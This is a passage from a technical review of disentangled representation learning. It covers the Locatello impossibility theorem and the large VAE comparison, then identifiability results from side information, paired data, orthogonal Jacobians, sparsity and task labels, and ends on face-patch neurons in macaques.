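1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value that has the same percentile in a standard normal distribution. The factors are now independent standard Gaussians.
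3. Multiply the list of Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix A, meaning a rotation or reflection, that has no zero entries. The round cloud does not change.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, so that each output gets back the distribution of the original factor.

Only step 3 combines different factors. The other steps stretch each coordinate separately, with non-zero slope except at exceptional points. The derivative of output i with respect to factor j is therefore Aᵢⱼ times non-zero numbers, and it is non-zero because Aᵢⱼ is. Suitable matrices exist in any number of dimensions. For three factors, one has 1/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 everywhere else. A continuous family of such matrices gives infinitely many functions f.

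The table follows four points through the construction for two uniform factors and a rotation of 45 degrees.

| Factors | As Gaussians | After rotation | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.818, 0.818) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.182, 0.818) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.5, 0.965) |

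The midpoint of the square maps to itself. From there, raising the first factor from 0.5 to 0.9 moves both outputs to 0.818, while raising the second factor moves them in opposite directions. Over the whole square, the outputs are still independent and uniform. Rotating the uniform factors directly would have turned the square into a diamond, which is easy to tell from a square. Converting the factors to Gaussians before the rotation and back to uniforms afterwards avoids this.

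Suppose that a program draws a disc whose horizontal position is the first factor and whose brightness is the second. Another program starts from the outputs in the last column, applies the inverse of f, and then draws the disc. Given (0.818, 0.818), it recovers (0.9, 0.5) and draws the same picture as the first program does from (0.9, 0.5). Both programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A network with one unit for position and one for brightness is disentangled if the first program is the true source of the pictures, but if the second program is the true source, each unit mixes both factors. A learning method trained only on the pictures gives the same result in both cases, so its result is wrong in at least one of them.

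More unlabelled data would not single out the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of labelled examples grows.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every generative model with independent factors, but a method can still succeed on a particular dataset. For example, it might recover the position and brightness of discs every time because its built-in preferences happen to suit the way these factors determine the pixels. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires inductive biases in both the method and the dataset. The method has to favour some solutions over others, and the favoured solutions have to match the true factors of the dataset.

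The β-VAE's unit-by-unit noise is a bias of this kind, but it favours the true axes only when some factors affect reconstruction more than others. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that many deep generative models, including VAEs, assume a Gaussian prior over their latent variables, which reintroduces the rotation problem from linear analysis.

The alternative programs may seem too contrived to worry about. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) develop this objection in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, pointing out that in the rotated solution the function that produces the data depends on the exact distribution of the factors, a coincidence they would not expect in nature. The objection has force for uniform factors, but less for Gaussian ones, where steps 1, 2 and 4 only rescale and f is an ordinary rotation. In the Gaussian case, a program controlled by the sum and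 difference of two factors is no stranger than one controlled by the factors themselves.

The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent and have a probability density. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold for dependent factors. Gresele and colleagues note that the Darmois construction produces independent components even when the sources are dependent. They conclude that no fixed prior on the factors is enough to make them identifiable when the data points are independent draws.

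Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the theorem as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. Locatello and colleagues themselves write that the result may not surprise readers who know the ICA literature, and say that the novelty is the explicit construction of factors that are completely entangled with each other. The proof was still important for machine learning, where many researchers had been developing unsupervised methods without stating which assumptions made them work.

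### Whether the same limit applies to abstraction

With standard Gaussian factors, f is an ordinary rotation. It destroys disentanglement but preserves abstraction, as it did between codes A and B. So if rotations are the only ambiguity, learning without labels can lose disentanglement but not abstraction.

Even the bent version for uniform factors does little harm to linear decoding. In the table above, the two outputs add up to more than 1 exactly when the first factor is above 0.5. Suppose a linear decoder learns to separate low from high values of the first factor using only the points (0.1, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5). The outputs at these points are (0.182, 0.182) and (0.818, 0.818), so the decoder weights the two outputs equally and sets its threshold at 1. It is therefore right for every value of the second factor. A linear estimate of the first factor's exact value still accounts for about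 95% of its variance.

But many other functions also preserve the distribution of the factors. Take two standard Gaussian factors and rotate each point about the origin by 90 degrees times its distance from the origin, so that points at a distance of 1 make a quarter turn and points at a distance of 2 make a half turn. The points at any given distance are spread evenly around a circle and stay evenly spread when it turns, so the overall distribution doesn't change.

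| First factor | Second factor | Distance | Rotation | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 90° | (0, 1) |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 90° | (0, −1) |
| +1 | 1.73 | 2 | 180° | (−1, −1.73) |
| −1 | 1.73 | 2 | 180° | (1, −1.73) |

When the second factor is 0, the coding direction for the first factor is (0, 2). When the second factor is 1.73, the direction is (−2, 0). These directions are at right angles, so PS is 0. A decoder trained on the top two rows uses only the second output, with a threshold of 0, so it classifies both of the bottom two rows as negative and performs at chance. Over the whole distribution, the best linear decoder gets the sign of the first factor right about 74% of the time, and the best linear estimate of its value accounts for about 32% of the variance. Without the twist, both figures would be 100%. The twist loses no information, since anyone who knew the rule could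 reverse it.

Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, describe a version of this twist for uniform factors and credit it to Hyvärinen and Pajunen. They rotate the points of a disc inside the square about its centre, by an angle that varies with distance from the centre and falls to zero at the disc's edge. Points outside the disc stay fixed. Knowing the correct code near the edges of the factors' range would therefore not determine it in the middle.

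The theorem doesn't cover binary variables, which have no density, but a similar ambiguity arises for the monkeys' context c and value v. If all four conditions are equally common, c is independent of both v and the product cv, which records whether c and v agree. Unlabelled data therefore cannot show whether the true factors are c and v or c and cv. If a learner gives c and cv a neuron each, the code is disentangled and abstract for context and agreement, but a linear decoder cannot read value from it, since value depends on whether the two neurons agree.

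Unlabelled data alone therefore guarantees neither abstraction nor disentanglement. If a linear decoder can read the factors from some code, assumptions that narrow the alternatives to rotations of that code are enough to guarantee abstraction. Disentanglement also requires choosing a particular rotation.

### A comparison of 12,000 networks

A theorem about all possible datasets does not show how existing methods behave on the datasets researchers use, so Locatello and colleagues tested six methods: the β-VAE, a version of it with gradually rising capacity, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two variants of DIP-VAE. They trained each method on seven datasets, using six regularization strengths (settings such as β that control how strongly the extra penalty counts) and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 networks. All the networks had the same architecture and ten latent units. The datasets were dSprites,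 three versions of it with coloured shapes or altered backgrounds, and one set of images each of cars, toys and simple 3D scenes. Because the researchers knew the factors in each dataset, they could score the networks with six metrics, including MIG, DCI disentanglement and the original β-VAE score.

As intended, stronger regularization generally made the encoder's noisy activities less dependent on each other, as measured by total correlation. But researchers normally use the means, without the noise, as the representation, and the total correlation of the means generally rose. The exception was the DIP-VAE variant that directly penalizes covariances between the means.

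To see which choices mattered, the team tried to predict each network's score from how it was trained. The objective (the choice of method) explained 37% of the variance in scores on average, and the objective and regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and other random parts of training. With a lucky seed, a network trained with a poor setting often outscored one trained with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

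Locatello and colleagues conclude that the objective matters less than regularization strength and the seed. Their percentages support this only for strength and seed combined, because adding regularization strength raised the explained variance by 22 points, less than the objective explained by itself. They also fixed the six strengths for each method in advance, and they acknowledge that some methods might have scored higher with other values.

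Because results depend so much on settings and chance, a user needs a way to pick a good network. The team looked for a way to do this without labels on the new dataset. No regularization strength worked consistently well across datasets. Quantities available without labels, such as reconstruction error, the KL penalty and total correlation, showed no clear relationship with the disentanglement scores. One would expect this if entangled and disentangled codes fit the images about equally well, although imperfect training could produce the same pattern.

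The last option was to find good settings where labels exist and reuse them elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, the team picked the settings with the best score for one seed, metric and dataset. They then trained a network with those settings from a different seed and compared it with a randomly chosen one.

| Test of the chosen settings | Trials in which they did at least as well as a random choice |
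|---|---|
| Same metric, same dataset | 80.7% |
| Different metric, same dataset | 62.6% |
| Same metric, different dataset | 59.3% |
| Different metric, different dataset | 54.9% |

Settings matter, as the figure of 80.7% shows, but reaching that figure requires labels for the dataset. The last figure is only slightly better than chance, even with ties counted in favour of the chosen settings. Settings transferred best between similar datasets. Rankings of settings by DCI disentanglement agreed strongly between dSprites and its coloured version, but not between other pairs of datasets.

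These results show that the inductive biases of the six methods were too weak to produce disentangled codes reliably, even on simple synthetic or carefully controlled images. They do not confirm the theorem, which would be true even if every network had succeeded. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended the study to over 14,000 networks, eight datasets and seven metrics and reached the same conclusions. They also found that what counts as disentangled differs systematically between metrics. Neither version of the study found that higher scores reliably let later tasks be learned from fewer examples.

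### Choosing a model without labels

UDR, the ranking method of Duan and colleagues, was the most direct response to the selection problem. Its rankings agree moderately with scores that use the true factors. This does not contradict the theorem, because UDR relies on the assumption that only disentangled networks resemble one another, which is an inductive bias.

The theorem's argument also applies to choosing among trained networks. Any rule for ranking networks without labels depends only on the images and the networks. Two worlds that produce the same images give the rule the same inputs, so the same network ranks first in both, even if it is disentangled in only one. A label-free rule can therefore work on data that meet its assumptions, but it cannot work on all data.

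In 2022, *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* proposed another method for choosing between VAEs without labels. The method's rankings correlated well with performance on later tasks, but the paper still described selection without labels as an open problem.

A few labels help considerably. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) trained 23,040 networks without labels, then used a few labelled images only to choose among them. Locatello reports in his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), which summarises this line of work, that labels for about 0.01% to 0.5% of a dataset were enough to train and identify disentangled networks on seven datasets, even when the labels were imprecise. For the 737,280 images of dSprites, that is about 70 to 3,700 labelled images.

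## Assumptions and labels that make the factors recoverable

The few labels in Locatello's experiments helped researchers pick a disentangled network from many that fitted the images about equally well. Allowing fewer models can also resolve the ambiguity. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general method for working out how much ambiguity remains. A model consists of a distribution for the factors and a mixing function that turns factors into data. If a change of the factors respects the assumptions about both parts, it produces another model that fits the data equally well.

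Linear ICA assumes that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian and that the data are a linear mixture of them. These assumptions determine the factors up to changes of order, sign, scale and offset. None of these changes mixes the factors, so the learned code is disentangled. When a method's assumptions also allow rotations, it can guarantee at most an abstract code.

### Side information and paired examples

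Side information is an observed variable u that comes with each data point, such as its class, the time or the camera that took the picture. Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, describe research showing that factors become recoverable if they are independent of each other at each value of u and their distributions change enough with u. In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues built these assumptions into a VAE called iVAE.

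A short argument for Gaussian factors shows why it helps. Consider how much more probable an image x is in class u than in class u₀. Every model that fits the data must give the same answer. Suppose that every factor has a variance of 1 in every class, and only the means mⱼ differ. Then

log p(x|u) − log p(x|u₀) = Σⱼ (mⱼ(u) − mⱼ(u₀)) zⱼ + constant.

The Jacobian term, which describes how the mixing function stretches space, is the same for both classes and cancels. An alternative code z′ of the same kind gives the same left-hand side, so weighted sums of z equal weighted sums of z′, up to constants. With d factors and d + 1 classes whose means differ in d independent directions, one can solve these equations to write z as a linear function of z′. The variances are 1 in both codes, so this function is a rotation or reflection plus a shift. Classes that differ only in their means therefore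 guarantee abstraction but don't distinguish code A from code B.

If the variances also change between classes, the equation gains a term in zⱼ² for each factor. With 2d + 1 sufficiently different classes, each zⱼ and each zⱼ² is a weighted sum of the units of z′ and their squares. If zⱼ contained two different units, zⱼ² would contain their product, and if zⱼ contained the square of a unit, zⱼ² would contain its fourth power. The weighted sums include neither kind of term, so each factor must be a shifted and rescaled copy of one unit, and z′ is disentangled.

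In 2020, Locatello, Poole and colleagues used paired examples instead. The two images in a pair share some factors and differ in others, such as two photographs of one face in different light. A learner can then look for codes in which some units stay the same within each pair. This rules out code B, because both of its neurons change when only the value changes.

Pairs can also be used to determine whether the true factors are context and value (c and v) or context and agreement (c and cv), which unlabelled data cannot do. When two conditions share the value but differ in context, both neurons change in a code with one neuron for c and one for cv, whereas only one changes in a code for c and v. But the pairs have to vary in which factor they share. If they always shared the context and differed in value, only the cv neuron would change, and the pairs could not rule out the code for c and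 cv.

Pairs show only whether a factor changed, so they can't rule out any one-to-one relabelling of its levels. For example, a neuron that fires at 2, 3 and 1 spikes per second for small, medium and large objects would pass every test based on such pairs. The factor is then disentangled, but a linear decoder may not be able to read it. This is less of a problem for continuous factors, because a smooth one-to-one function of a single number either always rises or always falls, so a threshold still separates high values from low ones.

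### Orthogonal effects

Other theorems restrict how the factors produce the data, most of them by constraining the Jacobian. The Jacobian is a table with one row per pixel and one column per factor. Each entry is the rate at which one pixel changes with one factor, so each column describes how a small change in one factor affects the whole image.

In an image of a uniformly bright disc on a black background, the column for brightness is positive everywhere on the disc. The column for horizontal position is positive at the leading edge, where pixels light up as the disc moves, and negative at the trailing edge. Two columns are orthogonal if the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. The brightness column is orthogonal to the position column because the products at the two edges cancel, but not to the size column, because increasing either brightness or size brightens the pixels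 at the edge.

Gresele and colleagues proposed that the columns of separate factors should be orthogonal at every point. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) shows that orthogonality alone does not single out the factors. For example, a ball's location on a field can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and direction from the centre, and both descriptions have orthogonal columns.

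They therefore add the condition that every combination of factor values can occur. On a square field, the horizontal and vertical coordinates meet this condition because every horizontal position occurs with every vertical one. Distance from the centre and direction do not, because the greatest possible distance depends on the direction. On a field shaped like a section of a ring, distance from the ring's centre and direction meet the condition, but the horizontal and vertical coordinates do not.

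Under these conditions and some technical ones, they prove that any two models that produce the same data have the same factors, up to reordering and a smooth stretching of each factor. The factors need not be independent. Hot weather may be rare at high altitude, for example, as long as it can occur. The proof for three factors follows, and the same argument works for any number.

1. Let u be the factors of an image according to one model and h(u) its factors according to the other. Both models describe the same small changes of the image, each with its own set of perpendicular directions. The Jacobian of h is therefore D₁⁻¹RD₂, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal tables of column lengths, and R is a rotation or reflection that converts one set of directions into the other. So far, R may vary from point to point.
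2. Stretch each factor until the possible combinations fill a cube. This changes only D₁ and D₂. Now h maps the cube smoothly onto itself, so it takes faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
3. Suppose that the face where u₁ = 1 lands on the face where h₂ = 0. Moving along the original face changes u₂ and u₃ but keeps h₂ at 0. The entries of R that link h₂ to u₂ and u₃ must therefore be zero. Each row and column of R has length 1, so the entry linking h₂ to u₁ is +1 or −1, and the rest of its column is zero.
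4. Each edge belongs to two faces, which fix two rows and two columns of R in this way. Only +1 or −1 is then possible for the remaining entry. Along the edge, R only reorders the factors and flips signs. It varies continuously and cannot jump from one reordering to another, so it is constant along the edge.
5. Three edges meet at each corner, one for each factor. At the corner, all the derivatives of R with respect to any single factor are zero. One of the technical conditions says that if all such derivatives vanish at a point, the mixed derivatives, which involve several factors at once, vanish too. All the derivatives of R are then zero at the corner.
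6. The models use analytic functions, whose derivatives at one point determine them everywhere on a connected region. R is therefore the same reordering throughout the cube, and each factor of one model depends on exactly one factor of the other.

The condition in step 5 excludes transformations that the earlier steps allow. One example, in a square, is a rotation by an angle proportional to u₁(1 − u₁)u₂(1 − u₂), which is zero along every side and grows towards the middle. Simon and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that a joint effect that no single factor shows would be a mechanism belonging to no factor. The condition is reasonable as a definition of separate factors, but it is hard to see how anyone could test it on real images.

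They also prove a version for independent factors, whose range may be unlimited. In this version, the geometric argument leaves only one constant rotation undetermined. As in linear ICA, this ambiguity disappears if at most one factor is Gaussian.

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that learn a probability distribution, on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. All the networks fitted the data equally well. Those without a constraint consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with a penalty on non-orthogonal columns often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. The data were designed to meet the main assumptions, so the experiment shows that training can find the solution when those assumptions hold. Enforcing orthogonality efficiently in high dimensions is still an open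 problem.

### Sparse and diverse effects

Different factors may instead affect different parts of the data. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, prove several theorems based on this kind of assumption. In the simplest, each factor controls its own set of pixels, as separate objects in a scene might. A weaker version lets the sets overlap, for instance through shadows or reflections, as long as no set contains another. This version needs further conditions, including that the learned Jacobian has no more non-zero entries than the true one. Neither version assumes that the factors are independent.

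In these theorems, a factor can have several dimensions, such as all the properties of one object. The method then recovers each object's group of properties, up to reordering of the groups and any invertible change within each group. One set of units may therefore describe a cup and another a plate, while each unit for the cup mixes its position with its colour. The theorems guarantee disentanglement only between objects. The cup's position may not be represented abstractly either, because the change within a group need not be linear.

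The bright disc fails even the weaker condition. Moving it changes only pixels at its edge, and those pixels also change with brightness, so the set of pixels affected by position lies inside the set affected by brightness. Nguyen and Fu avoid this problem by allowing every factor to affect every pixel and requiring only that the effects are diverse enough. Each row of the Jacobian lists the effects of the factors on one pixel. Treated as points, these rows have to spread far enough in all directions. Training then maximises the volume associated with the Jacobian while limiting the size of each row.

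Nguyen and Fu's condition requires each factor to have at least one observed feature that increases strongly when the factor increases and at least one that decreases strongly. They expect data with many more features than factors to meet this condition more easily. But adding pixels does not help when the factor is the brightness of a disc on a black background, because brightening the disc never makes any pixel darker. They tested the method on synthetic data and on measurements of gene activity in single cells.

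### The principal directions that a VAE prefers

A VAE's units tend to have orthogonal effects, although nobody designed VAEs to produce them. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this tendency to the encoder's noise, which is independent for each unit. If the encoder could correlate the noise between units, rotating the code would leave the training objective unchanged. Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers chose independent noise mainly because it makes the computation easier.

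The effect depends on the column lengths of the decoder's Jacobian. If ℓⱼ is the length of the column for unit j, noise with variance σⱼ² in that unit adds about ℓⱼ²σⱼ² to the squared reconstruction error. For units that carry information, the part of the KL penalty that depends on the noise is almost entirely −½ ln σⱼ², so a fixed penalty fixes the product of the variances. With two units and a product of 1, the smallest error the noise can add is 2ℓ₁ℓ₂.

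Rotating the code changes the lengths of the two columns, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, but not the area of the parallelogram they span. This area is ℓ₁ℓ₂ times the sine of the angle between the columns, so ℓ₁ℓ₂ is smallest when the columns are at right angles. Rolínek and colleagues prove that, for any number of units, the columns are orthogonal at every best solution when the other parts of the objective stay fixed.

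Their worked example is a decoder with units x and y and three outputs, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The squared column lengths are 50 and 3, so the smallest error for this code is 2√150 ≈ 24.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the error to 52.4. Because the original columns are not quite orthogonal, the best code is rotated about 5 degrees from x and y and has an error of 23.2, so a VAE would mix the two slightly.

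These preferred axes are the ones principal component analysis (PCA) would find. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. A nonlinear VAE does something similar around each data point. It disentangles the factors when their effects on the image happen to lie along these local directions and differ in strength.

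Like the hypothesis of Burgess and colleagues, the PCA account gives no preferred axes when two factors have orthogonal effects of equal strength, because every rotation then gives orthogonal columns of the same lengths. The formal result therefore requires the strengths to differ, and neither account explains how networks separate the horizontal and vertical position of the dSprites shapes. Simon and colleagues suggest an answer by arguing that a VAE combines local orthogonality with a push for independence across the dataset. Positions that fill a square evenly have independent coordinates only along its sides, so independence could fix the axes. It could not do so for two Gaussian factors, because their cloud of points is round.

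Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested how much the methods depend on variance by making mild changes to each image in standard datasets. The changes shifted the variance slightly and preserved the factors perfectly. On the altered datasets, the leading VAE-based methods failed to produce disentangled representations, while a non-VAE method performed as well as before. High scores on the original datasets therefore came partly from how variance is distributed in those datasets.

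Two other experiments removed the restriction on the noise. Rolínek and colleagues allowed the encoder's noise to be correlated between units. Simon and colleagues replaced the encoder's normal distribution with a more flexible one generated by a normalizing flow.

| Study and dataset | Score | β-VAE | β-VAE without the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues, dSprites | adapted MIG | 0.33 | 0.12 |
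| Rolínek and colleagues, linear mixture of two factors | adapted MIG | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Simon and colleagues, dSprites | MIG | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Simon and colleagues, 3D shapes | DCI disentanglement | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Disentanglement fell in every case, even though the flexible encoder could match the independent prior more closely. Penalising dependence between units therefore cannot fully explain why VAEs disentangle. The scores again varied with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 0.30 for the β-VAE on the 3D shapes.

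### Tasks as labels

Labels can also constrain a representation without specifying the factors. If a network has to answer many yes-or-no questions about each input, its code must contain whatever the answers depend on. Johnston and Fusi tested this with five factors. A fixed network first scrambled the factors into a sparse code with about 190 effective dimensions. Readouts of this code trained on half of the factor space did much worse on the other half. A second network received the code and learned several random tasks at once. Each task divided the factor space with a flat boundary that generally depended on all five factors.

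When the network was trained on one task, its last hidden layer collapsed to a single dimension that separated the two answers. As the number of tasks passed the number of factors, the code became abstract, and the network could learn new tasks from few examples. The table gives the number of tasks needed to reach a threshold on each of the two abstraction measures, both taken in the half of the factor space that the decoder had not seen.

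| Training tasks | Classifier above 90% | Linear estimate above r² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with flat boundaries | 8 | 9 |
| One answer more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each task applies to only part of the factor space | 14 | 14 |
| Each training example has a label for only one task | 11 | 14 |

Johnston and Fusi explain the result by counting dimensions. The network's outputs are weighted sums of the hidden activity, so training strengthens the patterns of activity that the correct answers require. When all the tasks have flat boundaries in the same five-dimensional space, their correct answers are correlated and span only about five dimensions, however many tasks there are. The simplest solution shared by the tasks is close to a linear copy of the factors.

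The explanation also predicts that the method should fail when the answers to different tasks are almost unrelated. The researchers created such tasks by cutting the factor space into a grid and assigning the cells to the two answers at random, and the network did not recover the factors. However, the code remained strongly abstract when the network learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries alongside more than 45 grid tasks. Johnston and Fusi predict that training animals on tasks that involve only three of five variables will make those three abstract but not the other two.

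The β-VAE aims for one factor per unit, but Johnston and Fusi do not, and task labels of this kind could not guarantee it. If the factors are replaced with any invertible linear mixture of them, and every boundary is adjusted to match, every label stays the same. Tasks with flat boundaries therefore determine the factors at best up to a linear map.

Vafidis and colleagues prove when such tasks are enough. In their setting, a network receives a series of noisy observations of the true factors, x*, which an unknown one-to-one function may have distorted. For each task i, it has to report the probability that cᵢ·x* is greater than bᵢ, where cᵢ is the direction at right angles to the task's boundary and bᵢ is an offset. The theorem has four conditions:

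- The network reports the correct probabilities given the observations.
- There are at least as many tasks as factors.
- The directions cᵢ span the whole factor space, so no factor is missing from all the tasks.
- The observations contain noise.

The network's internal state must then contain the best estimate of x* that the observations allow. Noise matters because it turns a probability into a measure of distance. Without noise, the correct answer is always 0 or 1 and shows only which side of the boundary x* is on. With noise of standard deviation σ in each of t observations, and cᵢ of length 1, a reported probability Yᵢ corresponds to a distance from the boundary of

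cᵢ·μ − bᵢ = (σ/√t) × Φ⁻¹(Yᵢ),

where μ is the estimate of x*, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the standard normal distribution back into the value below which that share lies.

For example, suppose σ is 0.2 and there are four observations, so σ/√t is 0.1. One task is to decide whether x₁ > 0, and another is to decide whether 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ > 0. If the network outputs probabilities of 0.977 and 0.841, the point's distances from the two boundaries are 0.2 and 0.1. The estimate of x₁ is therefore 0.2, and solving 0.16 + 0.6x₂ = 0.1 gives −0.1 for x₂. With D factors, D distances locate a point in the same way.

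If the network's last step is a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns activity into probabilities, it almost cancels Φ⁻¹. The activity just before the sigmoid is then approximately a linear function of μ, so a linear decoder can read each factor. But in the example, that activity is proportional to (x₁, 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂), and the directions for the two factors are only 51 degrees apart. If the factors are binary, the activity patterns form another sheared square, and a decoder trained to read x₂ at one value of x₁ performs at chance when tested at the other.

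The minimum number of tasks therefore guarantees that the factors are linearly decodable, but a readout trained under limited conditions may not generalize. The theorem also shows that the directions become orthogonal when the boundaries are random and there are many more tasks than factors. The code is then close to a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the factors, which is enough for abstraction.

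Recurrent networks trained on two factors behaved as predicted. The directions approached right angles as the number of tasks grew, and a decoder tested on an unseen quarter of the factor space had a median r² of 0.96, compared with 0.97 when it had trained on all four quarters. In GPT-2 transformers, the directions were orthogonal once there were as many tasks as factors. Adding noise during training made the code generalize better but increased errors on the training tasks. With more noise, three tasks gave about the same generalization as twelve.

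Johnston and Fusi obtained abstract codes without this kind of noise. This does not contradict the theorem, because its conditions are only sufficient for a guarantee, and networks may reach the same result because of how they learn. The result also depends on the network's activation function. Yang and colleagues found that abstraction in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative input, depends less on the structure of the labels and more on the structure of the inputs.

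Task labels can yield disentanglement if the tasks favour particular axes. Vafidis and colleagues cite a 2023 proof of this by Lachapelle and colleagues, for networks trained on tasks that each depend on only a few factors, with a penalty that keeps each task's readout sparse. A code that mixes the factors needs more units per task, so the penalty favours one factor per unit.

### Checking the assumptions on natural data

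Most of these assumptions concern unobserved factors. A researcher can sometimes reject them, for example if no code makes the units independent within each class. But a good fit does not confirm them, because the true factors may lie outside the set of models that the theorem considers. Simon and colleagues accept this limit for orthogonality, which they treat as part of the definition of a factor rather than a property to verify in a dataset.

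The definition can exclude factors that people would name. For the bright disc, brightness and size have non-orthogonal effects. Size and contrast (brightness times radius) have orthogonal effects, because changing the size at constant contrast does not change the sum of the squared pixel values. But if every brightness occurs with every size, a small disc can never reach the highest contrast of a large one, so some combinations of size and contrast never occur. Neither pair meets both conditions, so the theorem does not apply to this very simple set of images.

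Whether every combination of factor values occurs depends on the dataset. Natural data may contain no hot places at high altitude, even though they can exist, as in a heated mountain hut. Researchers can fill such gaps when they design a dataset, but they need to know the factors to find the gaps.

An easier test is to train the same method again from a different random seed. Squires and Ravikumar cite evidence that sparse autoencoders, which extract concepts from the activity of other networks, can find quite different concepts in the same data when only the seed changes. Such disagreement shows that the method's assumptions, as implemented, don't determine a single answer. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because every run could share the same bias, as VAEs do when they follow the principal directions.

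Task labels are easier to check because researchers can observe them and test whether readouts generalize to new conditions. Researchers cannot directly verify that the boundaries are flat in the space of the true factors, but Johnston and Fusi found that networks trained on moderately curved boundaries still developed abstract codes. For disentanglement, the most direct check is to label the factors for a small sample and compare them with the units, though the sample may not represent conditions that are rare or missing in the data.

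## The claim that single face-patch neurons match disentangled units

Comparing labelled factors with single units is harder in a brain than in a network, because nobody knows in advance which properties of an image a neuron might follow. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues trained a β-VAE on unlabelled photographs of faces to propose these properties. They then compared its units with single neurons in two monkeys that had seen the same faces. The neurons resembled the β-VAE's units more closely than those of any other model they tried. They concluded that the visual system may plausibly learn by disentangling. If so, this part of the brain has a code like code A, with one factor per neuron.

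### Face patches and preferred axes

Face patches are clusters of neurons in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. Researchers locate them with a brain scan, then lower electrodes into them. The anterior medial patch (AM) lies furthest forward. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, She, Benna and colleagues (2024) describe it as carrying a strong signal for facial identity. Further back, in the middle face patch, Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009) found cells tuned to the geometry of facial features, which they report in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*. Most of this tuning was ramp-shaped, so a cell might fire more and more as one measurement of the face increased.

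Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, turned such observations into a formula. They described each face by 50 numbers, using a scheme known as the active appearance model (AAM). Half of the numbers concern the face's shape, such as its width, and half its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. According to The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*, they drew 2,000 random faces from this space. Each face cell's firing rate was proportional to the position of the face along a single axis:

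r = w·f + b

Here f is the list of the face's features, w is the cell's list of weights and b is its baseline. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, which is a direction in the space of faces, whereas the axes of a neural population are the activities of its neurons.

Suppose faces had only two features, and a cell had weights of 3 and 4 and a baseline of 10 spikes per second. A face with features (1, 0) would make the cell fire at 13 spikes per second. So would a face with features (5, −3), because 15 − 12 + 10 = 13. The two faces differ along the direction (4, −3), which doesn't affect the cell because it is at right angles to the preferred axis. Chang and Tsao tested this prediction by constructing faces that looked drastically different but drew identical responses from a cell. About 200 cells are enough to reconstruct a face by linear decoding, according to the paper's highlights,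 reprinted in MindBlog's *Cracking the brain's code for facial identity* (2017).

Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, disputed the claim that the study had "cracked the code". They called the rival idea, that a neuron fires for only one person, a straw man, and pointed out that neuroscientists had long proposed population codes for faces. Their criticism concerns how much the study settled. The linear relationship has held up in later recordings, including those of She and colleagues, but only under some conditions.

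She and colleagues classify the axis code as linear mixed selectivity. An AM neuron does look mixed when measured against the AAM's features, since earlier fits needed about six features per neuron. But these features come from principal component analysis of landmark positions and pixel values, and we have no particular reason to regard them as the true factors. If one coordinate of the face space ran along a neuron's preferred axis, the same neuron would have pure selectivity. We can always choose such a coordinate for one neuron, but it would be much more surprising if a dozen coordinates, learned from images alone, lined up with the preferred axes of most neurons in a large sample.

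### Recordings, networks and rival models

The recordings came from *Explaining face representation in the primate brain using different computational models* (Chang, Egger and colleagues, 2021). They covered 159 AM neurons in two male macaques, and each neuron responded at least about twice as strongly to faces as to other objects. The monkeys watched a screen that showed 2,100 photographs of faces in random order. Each photograph appeared three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time. The researchers counted each neuron's spikes between 50 and 350 milliseconds after each photograph appeared.

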